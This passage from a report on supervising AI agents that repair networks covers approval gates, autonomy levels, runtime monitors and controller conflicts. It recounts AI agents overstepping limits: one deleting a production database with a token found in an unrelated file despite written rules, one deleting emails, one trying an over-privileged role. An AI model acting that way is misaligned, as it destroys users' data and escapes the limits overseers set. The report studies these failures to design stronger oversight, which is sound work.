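| New system with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| New system with the adaptive gate | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The new system reduced false remediation by 39% compared with the runbook, but the runbook never escalated to a person, and the incidents counted as resolved include those that a person fixed after an escalation. The comparison is fairer when every learned method escalates about 34% of decisions. At that rate, the adaptive gate had a false remediation rate of 11.4%, compared with 14.1% for the fixed threshold, so it was better at selecting which cases to escalate.

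The system still exceeded its 10% limit. When Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to 5%, the rate fell to 7.8% and the system escalated 48.2% of decisions. An operator that wants a rate below 10% would therefore have to set a stricter limit and give its staff more to review.

Dai and colleagues also trained the system on decisions from a simulated policy instead of past decisions by real staff, and they treat escalation as reliable. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a tired engineer would catch the bad repairs sent to her.

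The gate's most questionable feature is that it escalates fewer decisions when staff are busier. It escalated 27.8% of decisions at an on-call load of 0.5, but only 2.8% at 0.8. Staff are busiest during large outages, when the fault may also be one the system has never seen. The risk limits still apply, but almost every repair that passes them would go ahead without review. An operator could keep a short list of actions that always need approval and call in more staff when the queue grows.

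### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Suppose three links connect a hospital to the network. An agent asks to take link A out of service for an update, and link A's traffic moves to link C. An hour later, the agent asks to switch off link B, which is idle, to save energy. Then it asks to restart the router on link C. Each request looks routine, and three engineers on different shifts might approve one each, which would leave the hospital with no connection.

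*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in office tasks. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so nothing in the request reveals the violation.

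They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
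| The same facts, with a summary of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more of the facts. The summary may also have helped, but after statistical adjustment the difference could be from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. When the harm depended on how several steps were linked, reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens. An engineer who expects one harmful proposal in 100 would probably be less alert than volunteers who saw one in every two.

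### Approving steps, plans or outcomes

An operator can ask staff to approve each step, the whole plan or the outcome:

| What staff approve | Hospital example | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | "Restart the router on link C" | A dangerous command | Harm from the combination |
| The whole plan | Update A, switch off B, restart C | A bad sequence | Departures from the plan and changed conditions |
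| The outcome | Finish the work with at least one link always working | Any sequence that would break the stated limit | Harm that nobody thought to rule out |

Approving each step produces the most complete record but may give the reviewer little idea of the result. Huang imagines a log with 47 approvals and no information about their outcome.

People seem to review plans more carefully than single permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of single permission requests, though some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 48-participant study of four ways to supervise an agent. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through plans, but this didn't improve participants'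 ability to stop a problematic action as much once it became visible.

Reviewing the plan therefore can't replace checks while the agent works. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, though the plan may not be one. In the hospital example, a plan that was safe when approved in the morning would become dangerous if link C failed before the restart.

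Pausing at a few chosen points is one compromise. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks where they should save the most time, weighing each interruption against the work the agent would have to redo after an undetected error. In a test with 48 people, this cut task time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. But the model minimises time and assumes that people can redo the work. An operator should also place a check before any irreversible step, even if the check saves no time.

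When a person approves an outcome, the approval covers sequences of actions that nobody listed, but something has to enforce its limits at every step. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she gave permission. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. An operator should therefore store such limits outside the agent, where the agent can't lose or change them.

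For the hospital, an engineer could approve the plan together with the rule that one link must always work. The agent would have to ask again if the plan changed, and get separate approval before restarting the router on the last working link.

### When approval is worth the delay

An approval is worth the delay if:

chance the action is harmful × chance the reviewer catches it × harm avoided > cost of delay + expected cost of wrongly refusing a sound action

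For the subscriber database, suppose 1% of proposed restarts would each cause €2 million of harm and the reviewer catches 60% of those. Her review then prevents an average of €12,000 of harm per proposal. If the delay costs €1,000 and wrong refusals cost an average of €200, approval is clearly worthwhile. If fatigue reduces her detection rate to 5%, she prevents only €1,000 of harm, less than the €1,200 the review costs. For a handover offset whose worst result is €500 of dropped calls, a reviewer who catches 60% of harmful changes at the same 1% rate prevents only €3 of harm per proposal, less than the cost of even a €20 delay.

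These amounts are invented, but they suggest that approval best suits rare, severe actions that are hard to reverse and can wait for a proper check. Examples are restarting a database that a whole region depends on, loosening an agent's own limits, and deleting a live environment, as Kiro did at Amazon. Anthropic, whose experiment favours automatic checks, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

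Small, reversible adjustments don't justify the delay of human approval, and reviewing them uses up attention that staff need for dangerous ones. If a severe action has to happen within seconds, the operator must decide beforehand whether the controller may take it. If an agent proposes 200 severe actions a day, no reviewer is likely to check them all well, so the operator should make those actions easier to reverse or stop the agent from taking them.

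## Authority granted in advance and withdrawn on evidence

When staff can't check every severe action, the operator has to decide in advance which ones a machine may take. Bounded authority is permission for a machine to take specified actions within specified limits without asking. It is the part of a written control policy that software can enforce. A program can test whether the second router in a pair is working before allowing the first to restart, but it can't test whether an agent is "being careful".

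### What the operator writes down

Bilal and colleagues propose that operators specify this authority in an "operational assurance contract". It isn't a legal agreement. It is a set of terms that the operator's own systems enforce on the agent, and it has five parts. The limits in this example, for an agent that repairs routers, are invented:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | What the agent may read, propose and carry out | Read any router's measurements, propose any change, carry out only the restoring of an approved configuration |
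| Evidence | What it must collect before acting | Packet loss at both ends of the link and the router's recent changes |
| Gates | Checks it can't bypass | Permission, blast radius and the state of the second router |
| Rollout and rollback | How a change starts, how to undo it and what to record | One router at a time, with a saved copy of the old settings |
| Budgets | How much time, effort and risk it may use | 40 queries or 15 minutes, then call an engineer |

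Proposing a change and applying it are separate permissions, so an agent can draft a change to even the most critical router without being able to apply it. The requirements also get stricter as the agent's authority grows. An assistant that only reads data must show where its facts came from, while a closed-loop system needs a narrow list of permitted actions, automatic rollback and regular audits.

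The budgets make the agent stop. Bilal and colleagues point out that their procedure is certain to end only if every step uses up part of a budget or a stop rule applies. Otherwise an agent could keep producing the same useless plan indefinitely. With a limit of 40 queries, an agent that can't find the cause has to call an engineer while she still has time left in the review window.

Such gates are already common. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, compared eight commercial products for monitoring and repairing data systems, using the vendors' public descriptions, and found a policy or approval gate in all of them. The full contract is still a design template, and Bilal and colleagues don't claim that any operator has implemented every part. They also warn that even a correct gate covers only the rules and conditions someone has modelled.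 It can approve a harmful action if its evidence is out of date or the equipment doesn't carry out the command as given.

### A limit on the chance of a violation

The risk budget is the hardest part of the contract to apply. Bilal and colleagues write it as:

Pr(V(a, E) = 1) ≤ ε

Here a is the proposed action and E is the evidence the agent has collected. V equals 1 if the action would violate a policy or an invariant (a property that must always hold, such as a hospital having at least one working link). The operator chooses ε, the highest probability of a violation it will accept.

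If the operator sets ε at 0.1%, the limit allows an average of one violation every 100 days for an agent that makes ten repairs a day, but ten violations a day for a controller that makes 10,000 changes a day. The operator therefore has to choose ε based on the number of actions as well as the harm each violation could do.

It then has to estimate the probability, and it can't rely on the agent's own estimate, because a language model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. Bilal and colleagues require an estimate over a declared range of incidents and disturbances. A rate measured on quiet weekdays is weak evidence of the rate during a storm, when links fail together and measurements go missing.

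They also require an independent way to recognise violations. Suppose the gate relies on a network map that shows a backup link to the hospital, but a contractor removed that link last month. The gate approves a repair on the remaining link, the hospital loses its connection, and the gate records no violation. An operator that estimates risk from the gate's records will conclude that the agent never breaks the rules. A test call from the hospital would have revealed the failure.

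Writing a limit into a system doesn't ensure that the system meets it, as Dai and colleagues found when theirs exceeded its 10% limit on failed or harmful repairs.

### One router repair, from proposal to rollback

Microsoft has agents that repair the network behind its cloud service, Azure. Malik (2026), who works in Azure networking, describes the system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. It divides the work among four agents, which handle intake, planning, execution and verification. The repair below follows his design, but the router and the numbers are invented.

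Router A, which shares a data centre's traffic with router B, starts to drop 2% of packets. The intake agent classifies the incident, adds the network map and recent history, and decides whether the system is allowed to handle this type of fault. The planning agent finds that A's configuration differs from the approved one. It proposes moving all traffic to B, restoring the approved configuration on A and moving the traffic back. The plan must state what counts as success and when to abort.

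The system then checks the agent's permissions by confirming its identity, the risk class of the action and whether A is among the devices assigned to it. It also checks how many changes the agent has made recently and how many devices are being repaired at once. Restoring a configuration counts as a low-risk change here. The agent has no permission to erase the router, which would count as destructive.

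The system then estimates the blast radius by working out which services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong, whether the remaining equipment could carry the load, and whether other work could make the effects worse. A and B each carry 40 gigabits a second and can each handle 100, so B can carry all 80. If B failed during the repair, 300 customers would lose their connection, which is under the operator's limit of 500. If another team had been updating B, the system would have blocked the repair and called an engineer.

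The execution agent locks A against other changes, saves the current settings and moves the traffic, checking after each step that B is handling the load. These checks matter because, as Bilal and colleagues stress, a network can be safe before and after a change but not during it. For example, packets might circle between two routers while only one has the new settings.

With the approved configuration in place, packet loss falls to zero. The verification agent keeps monitoring for 30 minutes, and 12 minutes in, delay for customers in one building jumps from 5 to 60 milliseconds. An engineer had added the unapproved setting on A a week earlier to keep that building's traffic off a damaged cable, but had not recorded it. The verification agent restores the saved settings and passes the case to the staff. This removes the added delay but brings back the original packet loss, which the staff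 still have to fix.

If the agent had only compared A's settings with the approved configuration, it would have reported a successful repair. The operator has to measure the service customers receive to find out whether a repair worked.

### How Microsoft's agents gain and lose authority

Malik describes five levels of autonomy, which are separate from the telecom industry's Levels 0 to 5:

| Level | Name | What happens |
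|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | The agent suggests an action and a person carries it out |
| 1 | Supervised | The agent acts after a person approves |
| 2 | Monitored | The agent acts and a person reviews it afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | The agent acts without a person on approved types of incident |
| 4 | Self-improving | The agent can also revise its own procedures |

To move up a level, an agent has to do well enough on five measures for a minimum period. These are the share of incidents it resolves correctly, how long it takes to resolve them, the share of its actions that are unnecessary or wrong, how often the system has to roll back its changes, and how often people override it.

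Demotion is automatic. If too many repairs of one type fail within a set time, the agent drops to a lower level of authority for that type only. It might lose the right to restore configurations, for example, but keep the right to restart a stalled process. If failures rise sharply across all types, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. A pattern of overrides by staff triggers a review.

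Counting overrides can mislead at Level 2, because an engineer who stops reading the agent's reports will never override it, and the lack of overrides can be mistaken for approval. The operator could avoid this by counting only the actions that someone has demonstrably examined. At Level 4, an agent that rewrites its procedures no longer works quite as it did when it earned the promotion. It would be safer to treat each revised procedure as new and start it at a lower level.

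Demotion also takes effect only after failures are visible. If an agent makes ten repairs an hour and the system monitors each for 30 minutes, five more repairs may be under way before the first result is in. If they all contain the same mistake, the agent will have damaged several routers before the system confirms one failure. A cap on simultaneous changes is therefore as important as the demotion rule. With a cap of one, the agent would have to wait for each result, which would slow it down but limit a repeated mistake to a single router.

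Malik reports that after a gradual introduction over "multiple months", the agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help. Repairs took minutes instead of hours, which was about a hundred times faster. Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and none of those caused harm that customers could see. No action affected more of the network than the system had predicted.

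This is one of the few published accounts of agents that change a large live network, and the results are encouraging. But Malik doesn't report how many incidents the agents handled, exactly how long Microsoft observed them, or what thresholds they had to meet. The 90% covers only faults that engineers already understood well, and he doesn't say what share of all incidents those faults make up. Some of the speedup may also come from comparing the faults agents could handle with the broader set people used to handle.

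### What 300 clean repairs prove

The missing incident counts matter because a record without failures proves very little until it is long. Suppose an agent has made 300 repairs with no serious failure. If each repair fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5%:

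(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. An agent that fails seriously in one repair out of 100 would still get through 300 without a failure about one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower than 1%, but the record alone can't show that. A quick way to estimate the bound is to divide three by the number of clean repairs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean repairs needed | Time at ten repairs a day |
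|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 300 | 1 month |
| Above 0.1% | 3,000 | 10 months |
| Above 0.01% | 30,000 | 8 years |

At ten repairs a day, even a 0.1% rate of serious failure would mean three or four serious failures a year. If a serious failure could cut off a hospital, the operator can't wait for the agent's record to show that it is safe enough. Over eight years, the vendor will also replace the model several times, and one version's record is weak evidence about the next.

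The same arithmetic applies to Microsoft's unnecessary repairs. If there were 50 of them and none caused harm, up to 6% of such repairs could still harm customers. If there were 5,000, the bound falls to 0.06%. Readers can't tell which count is closer to the actual number. Bilal and colleagues recommend that studies report rare failures with the number of opportunities for them, and give a cautious range instead of claiming zero risk.

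The calculation also assumes that the repairs are independent, and in a network they often aren't. Suppose the 300 repairs came from 15 faults, each affecting 20 identical routers. If the 20 repairs for each fault either all succeed or all fail, the operator has 15 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 18%.

Correlated failures can also stay hidden for longer. Suppose two agents each make 100 repairs a day. For the first, each repair has an independent 1% chance of failing. For the second, a shared fault, such as a wrong network map, has a 1% chance each day of making all 100 repairs fail. Both average one failure a day. The first agent will almost certainly show failures within a week, and the operator can demote it. The second has a 74% chance of completing its first month with 3,000 successful repairs and no failures, and may be promoted just before 100 routers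 fail together.

Microsoft requires several separate runs of a model to agree on critical decisions. This can catch a random error, but if all the runs use the same inaccurate map, they will probably produce the same wrong repair.

An operator can create rare faults in a test network, where a failure harms nobody, instead of waiting for them to happen. Bilal and colleagues sketch a trial with 40 changes, half of them deliberately harmful. In their example, the system rolls back 18 of the 20 harmful changes and, by mistake, two of the 20 sound ones. That would be a detection rate of 90%, but with only 20 harmful cases the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. The operator can repeat such a trial hundreds of times and run it again for each new model, but it will cover only the faults that someone thought to create.

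### The PocketOS deletion

When an agent can do something irreversible, one failure may be too many, and withdrawing its authority afterwards won't undo the damage. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a routine task led to the deletion.

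The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a code that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took one command and nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent separate backup Crane could find was three months old.

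The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, but the Saturday bookings were over by then.

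PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions that nobody had requested. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed only the test copy would be affected. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the agent clearly had the instructions and deleted the volume anyway. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the systems receiving its commands have to enforce the limits.

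Whether the deletion could be undone depended on how the agent requested it. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article on Railway's own site, explains that a customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. The same request sent by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those requests too. An operator that believes an action is reversible therefore has to test every route an agent could use to take it.

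Malik lists reversibility as a requirement for all actions in Microsoft's system, but some actions can't be reversed, such as publishing customer records. An operator can prevent the agent from taking such actions, and can make some others reversible by adding a delay or saving a separate copy first. A delay helps only if someone notices in time. The car rental businesses would have noticed a missing database within 48 hours, but an archive that staff open once a year could be permanently lost before anyone looked.

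### Permissions wider than the task

Crane had created PocketOS's token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know that it could also delete data. The token covered everything in the account, and he blames Railway for offering no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or one environment, such as the test copy, but admits that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious.

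A token limited to the test copy would have stopped this deletion. But Abdelwahab describes limits on where a project token works, not on which actions it allows. If Crane had needed to change web addresses for the live service, a token limited to that service might still have let the agent delete its database. The operator needs to limit both where a token works and what it allows, so that a token for changing addresses can't also delete data or do anything else.

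Permissions tend to become too wide. When one is too narrow, the task fails and an engineer widens it the same day, but nobody has a reason to narrow one that is too wide until something goes wrong. Anthropic found this pattern among people who use Claude Code from the command line. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% had allowed every command, but another 43% had allowed something like "run any Python program", which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. These users are software developers, and operators may manage permissions on live networks more strictly.

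An agent can also widen its own permissions if it can grant permissions. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account, and an automatic check blocked the attempt.

An agent's real authority includes everything it can reach, such as forgotten tokens and any account it can create. A written list of permitted tools may leave much of this out. The operator can find out more by trying a few forbidden actions from the agent's account, for example deleting a dummy database.

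### Limits that loosen because things went well

A system that grants authority based on past success can relax its checks just before they are needed. This happened at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom operators, in July 2022. An algorithm decided how much checking each network change needed, though no AI agent was involved. The case comes from Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report that the Canadian regulator published.

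Rogers was upgrading the core of its network in seven phases and had rated the project as high risk. The first phases went well, so its risk-rating algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth to "Low". This allowed staff to proceed without extra scrutiny, senior approval or a laboratory test. While tidying up the configuration of some routers, they deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core. The core routers had no protection against overload and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, including access to the emergency number 911, and Rogers took about 26 hours to restore it.

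Five successful phases were very little evidence that the sixth would succeed. Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. But they weren't alike, because the sixth removed a filter that protected the core. Xona Partners state that industry practice requires close scrutiny and laboratory testing for such a change. Rogers has since replaced the algorithm and tests more changes in a laboratory.

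Past success can still count for something if the operator applies it only to similar changes. Bilal and colleagues suggest a risk score for each proposed change:

Risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Novelty is how much the change differs from changes known to be safe, and test coverage is the share of what the change touches that has been tested. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 and each weight is one third. Restoring an approved configuration on one router might have a blast radius of 0.1, a novelty of 0.1 and a coverage of 0.9, for a score of 0.1. Deleting the filter at Rogers might have had a blast radius of 1, a novelty of 0.5 and a coverage of 0, for a score of 0.83. The five earlier phases would have lowered only the novelty, and only to the extent that they resembled the sixth.

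With a weighted sum, a familiar and fully tested change that could still bring down the whole network would score only 0.33, which might be low enough to pass. Microsoft's system blocks any action above a set blast radius, whatever else is in its favour. With such a cap, an operator can let a good record speed up approval of routine repairs and still send every change that could cut off millions of customers to the laboratory first.

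## Automatic safety checks and conflicts between controllers

An operator sets a controller's permissions before it acts, but a permitted action can still go wrong if the network changes. If delay then exceeds its limit within seconds, an engineer can't react in time, so another program has to step in. In runtime assurance, an independent program monitors the running controller and can block it or replace it with a simpler one.

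### The Simplex design

Belter and Głąbowski trace this idea to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It suits systems whose best controller is too complex for anyone to guarantee its behaviour. It has four parts:

1. An advanced controller, such as a learned model, normally runs the service.
2. A simple controller stands ready. It might send all traffic along fixed routes, which uses the network less efficiently but which engineers can test thoroughly.
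3. A monitor measures the service and works out whether the simple controller could still bring it back within its limits.
4. A switch hands control to the simple controller while it can still do so.

The timing of the switch is critical because delay keeps rising for a while after the monitor reacts. Suppose the latency bound is 100 milliseconds and delay is normally about 40. Engineers have found that delay never rises by more than 4 milliseconds each second. The monitor takes a reading every second, switching takes two seconds, and the simple controller needs another five to stop the rise. In the worst case, delay rises for eight more seconds after it passes the switching point:

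latest switching point = latency bound − fastest rise × (reading interval + switching time + recovery time)

That gives 100 − 4 × (1 + 2 + 5) = 68 milliseconds. If the monitor waited until delay reached 90, it could peak at 122. The switching point changes with the conditions:

| Conditions | Time delay may keep rising | Latest switching point |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 seconds | 68 ms |
| A reading only every 5 seconds | 12 seconds | 52 ms |
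| Delay can rise by 8 ms each second | 8 seconds | 36 ms |
| The simple controller needs 25 seconds | 28 seconds | None |

A switching point of 36 milliseconds is below the normal delay, so the AI controller would never run. The operator would need a faster simple controller or a looser promise to customers. The fastest rise in delay is also only an estimate. A broken cable could push delay up faster than anything in the engineers' records, so the operator should switch somewhat earlier than the formula requires.

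The AI controller's own actions can make recovery impossible. If it switches off equipment that takes 20 seconds to restart, the simple controller needs 25 seconds to recover instead of five, and no switching point is early enough. The monitor therefore has to check proposed actions as well as the current delay, and block any action that would leave the simple controller unable to recover.

### Two acceptable actions that breach a latency bound

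Monitoring each controller separately isn't enough when several controllers share a network. Suppose two routes connect a city to a data centre, and the operator has promised a delay of at most 20 milliseconds. The north route has two fibres that can each carry 100 gigabits a second, and together they are carrying 60. The south route is busier, and its delay has risen to 18 milliseconds.

An energy-saving controller proposes to switch off one of the northern fibres. At the same moment, a rerouting controller proposes to move 45 gigabits a second from the south route to the north. The table shows what would happen on the north route:

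| Action | Traffic | Capacity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 200 | 8 ms |
| Switch off a fibre | 60 | 100 | 10 ms |
| Move traffic north | 105 | 200 | 9 ms |
| Both | 105 | 100 | Rises without stopping |

Both monitors approve their controllers' actions because each checks the network as it was before the other controller acted. Once both actions take effect, 105 gigabits arrive every second but only 100 can leave. The growing queue adds 50 milliseconds of delay every second, so delay rises from 10 milliseconds to the 20-millisecond limit in a fifth of a second. Soon afterwards, the routers run out of memory and drop packets.

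The monitors' responses could make the problem worse. If each monitor undoes its own controller's action, the network returns to its original state, and the controllers may then propose the same two actions again.

### Direct and indirect conflicts

Engineers have studied such conflicts most closely in multi-vendor O-RAN networks, where the near-real-time controller runs applications called xApps. These may come from companies that never tested them together. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual classification. In a direct conflict, two xApps try to set the same parameter to different values, as when one raises a cell's transmit power and another lowers it. In an indirect conflict, they change different parameters that affect the same measure of performance.

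The fibre example is an indirect conflict because one controller changes capacity, the other changes routes, and both changes affect delay. Software can find a direct conflict by comparing commands, but to find an indirect one it also needs information about how each setting affects the service.

O-RAN has a third class, implicit conflicts, whose causes are less obvious and may appear only once the network is running. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) says the official definitions make it hard to tell implicit conflicts from indirect ones. In its example of an implicit conflict, load balancing and energy saving interact so that many users moved to neighbouring cells get a poor signal and their handovers fail. This could arguably count as an indirect conflict under Almohammedi and colleagues' definition. Counts of each type from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

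Fixing a conflict between controllers can cost more than it saves. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) separates conflicts that repeatedly resolve themselves from those that repeatedly cause damage, and weighs the expected loss against the cost of intervening. If a conflict would cost €40 in poor service, and a €10 intervention would only reduce that loss to €35, the operator should leave the conflict alone.

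### Conflicts on a test network with five phones

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) produced conflicts between controllers on real radio equipment. They connected five phones to one 5G cell and divided its capacity among three network slices. One controller adjusted the slices' shares, which started at 34%, 33% and 33%. It cut a slice's share by a quarter if the slice used less than half of it, and added five percentage points to an overloaded slice's share if enough capacity was available. Another controller guaranteed 40% of the cell's capacity to one phone in each slice.

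The operator of such a cell couldn't have met these guarantees, because no slice could have more than 39% of the capacity and the three guarantees added up to 120%. During a 17-minute run, a detector that read the controllers' commands logged 147 direct conflicts, in which a phone's guarantee exceeded its slice's share. It also logged 49 indirect conflicts, in which the guarantees together exceeded the cell's capacity, and 11 implicit ones, in which a slice's share kept changing.

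These numbers don't measure how often conflicts happen in ordinary networks. Sinha and colleagues created the conflicts deliberately and used their own definitions of the three types. The detector also ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so the direct and indirect counts depend mainly on how long the test ran. The detector did not resolve the conflicts it found.

The experiment is more informative about the limits of checking controllers separately. Sinha and colleagues proved that the share-adjusting controller could never hand out more than 100% of the cell, but the cell still became overcommitted once the other controller ran. By their calculation, the share-adjusting controller reduced unmet demand by 12% to 33% compared with fixed shares, so removing it would have left more demand unmet.

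They also found that a slice's actual use exceeded its supposed maximum in 13% of measurements over a short period and 39% over a longer one. The radio software treated the maximum more as a weight than as a hard limit. A monitor that read only the commands would have reported every slice as within its limit.

### Rechecking the assumptions behind a decision

In September 2026, Belter and Głąbowski proposed a software layer between the controllers and the network to handle such conflicts. The layer would record each decision as an action, together with the assumptions that make it acceptable and the resources and other controllers it depends on. When the network changed, the layer would check the assumptions again. A decision that was valid when the controller made it could become invalid before it took effect, even though the controller had made no mistake.

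In the fibre example, the decision to switch off a fibre to save energy would include the assumption that traffic on the north route stays below, say, 80 gigabits a second. Moving traffic north, as proposed, would raise it to 105, so the layer would recheck the decision and find that it was no longer valid.

The layer could then respond in one of five ways:

| Response | In the fibre example |
|---|---|
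| Accept | Switch off the fibre, if no traffic is about to move |
| Modify | Put the fibre into a low-power mode from which it can restart quickly |
| Delay | Keep it on until traffic falls in the evening |
| Reject | Keep it on and cancel the request |
| Roll back | Switch it on again, if it is already off |

How to resolve a conflict between controllers depends on which controller has priority, how serious the effects are, whether the operator can reverse them and how much time is left. Keeping a service running would normally come before saving energy. Belter and Głąbowski leave open what to do when two controllers are equally important.

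A learned model doesn't come with a list of its assumptions, so the layer would have to assemble one. It could start with the operator's rules and a record of network conditions at the time of the decision, then add evidence from tools that estimate which inputs mattered to the model and from the results of earlier decisions. If the list were incomplete, the layer would treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stayed the same. This caution might block many harmless actions, because traffic changes constantly.

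The checks also have to fit within the time available:

decision time + checking time + execution time ≤ time allowed for the control loop

If a loop must finish within 100 milliseconds, and the decision takes 50 and its execution 30, 20 remain for checking. The layer would do the essential checks in that time and run slower analysis in the background for later decisions. If it couldn't resolve a conflict in time, it would reject the lower-priority action and let the other proceed. In the fibre example, this default works while both fibres are on. If one is already off, it is too late to reject the shutdown, and moving the traffic would overload the fibre still running. The layer would have to hold the traffic back until the other fibre restarted.

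Belter and Głąbowski propose an architecture and a mathematical model and illustrate them with an invented example, but they report no working version or test. They acknowledge that experiments are needed to determine how much delay the checks would add and how many controllers the layer could handle.

### What a digital twin can predict

A digital twin is a simulation of a network that uses measurements from the real one to stay up to date. It can estimate what an action will do before a controller carries it out. In the fibre example, a twin would predict the overload only if it simulated both proposals together.

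Belter and Głąbowski distinguish what is likely to happen from whether an action should go ahead under current conditions. Suppose a twin correctly predicts that switching off a cell near a hospital will save energy and leave delay at 60 milliseconds. The operator may still forbid it because that cell is the hospital's backup if another fails. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between what a system can infer, what it can verify, and what it has authority to carry out.

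The prediction may also be wrong. Almohammedi and colleagues tested how to resolve a direct conflict when the twin no longer matches the network. They simulated seven neighbouring cells with 42 users. In the central cell, an energy-saving xApp requested the lowest transmit power, while another xApp requested the highest to improve coverage and data rates. An arbiter program chose among 21 power settings from lowest to highest. It used a twin to predict each setting's score, the total data rate minus a penalty for power use.

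After each choice, the arbiter compared the predicted score with the measured one and kept a running average of the error. If the average reached a threshold, the arbiter stopped following the twin and used the setting with the best measured score so far. It returned to the twin once the predictions improved. Like Simplex, this method monitors a sophisticated decision-maker and has a simpler fallback.

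To make the twin inaccurate, Almohammedi and colleagues had it assume that neighbouring cells were transmitting at up to 10 decibels above their real power, which is a tenfold error. They measured regret, the gap between the score of the chosen setting and the best possible score. Here are some of the averages across different energy priorities and amounts of error, with regret scaled so that 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst:

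| Method | Regret | Service and power targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the twin, with a monitor and fallback | 0.017 | 74% |
| Always follow the twin | 0.159 | 72% |
| Always use the lowest power | 0.046 | 100% |
| Always use the highest power | 0.665 | 50% |

On average, following the twin unchecked was worse than ignoring it and always choosing the lowest power. The difference was largest when the twin's error was 10 decibels. At that error, with a low charge for energy, unscaled regret was 11.19 without the monitor and 0.55 with it. Total data rates were about 53 and 64 megabits a second, respectively.

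The monitor needs time to notice an error, because it averages over several measurements. If the twin starts out accurate and then has a constant error above the threshold, the number of control steps before the monitor reacts is:

ln(1 − threshold ÷ error) ÷ ln(0.7), rounded up

The 0.7 is the weight that the running average gives to its previous value. The monitor takes two steps to detect an error twice the threshold, and seven to detect one 10% above it. It never reacts to a constant error below the threshold.

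These results are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. The twin and the "live" network were versions of the same simulation, and the twin was accurate for the first ten steps, which gave the arbiter time to find a good fallback setting. Almohammedi and colleagues also chose the best-performing threshold from the same runs they used to evaluate it. They assumed that the best setting changes slowly, but after a football match, for example, a setting that worked well an hour earlier could be a poor fallback. They left indirect and implicit conflicts to future work.

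The arbiter also optimises a trade-off rather than enforcing a limit. It met 74% of the targets for minimum data rate and maximum power, whereas a policy of always using the lowest power met all of them. An operator with a latency bound would still need a separate monitor for delay.

### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

A correction can spread a fault when it relies on an assumption that the fault has made false. This happened on 12 November 2026, when Outlook email and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. The failure began in a gateway, a group of servers that passes users' requests to the services behind it.

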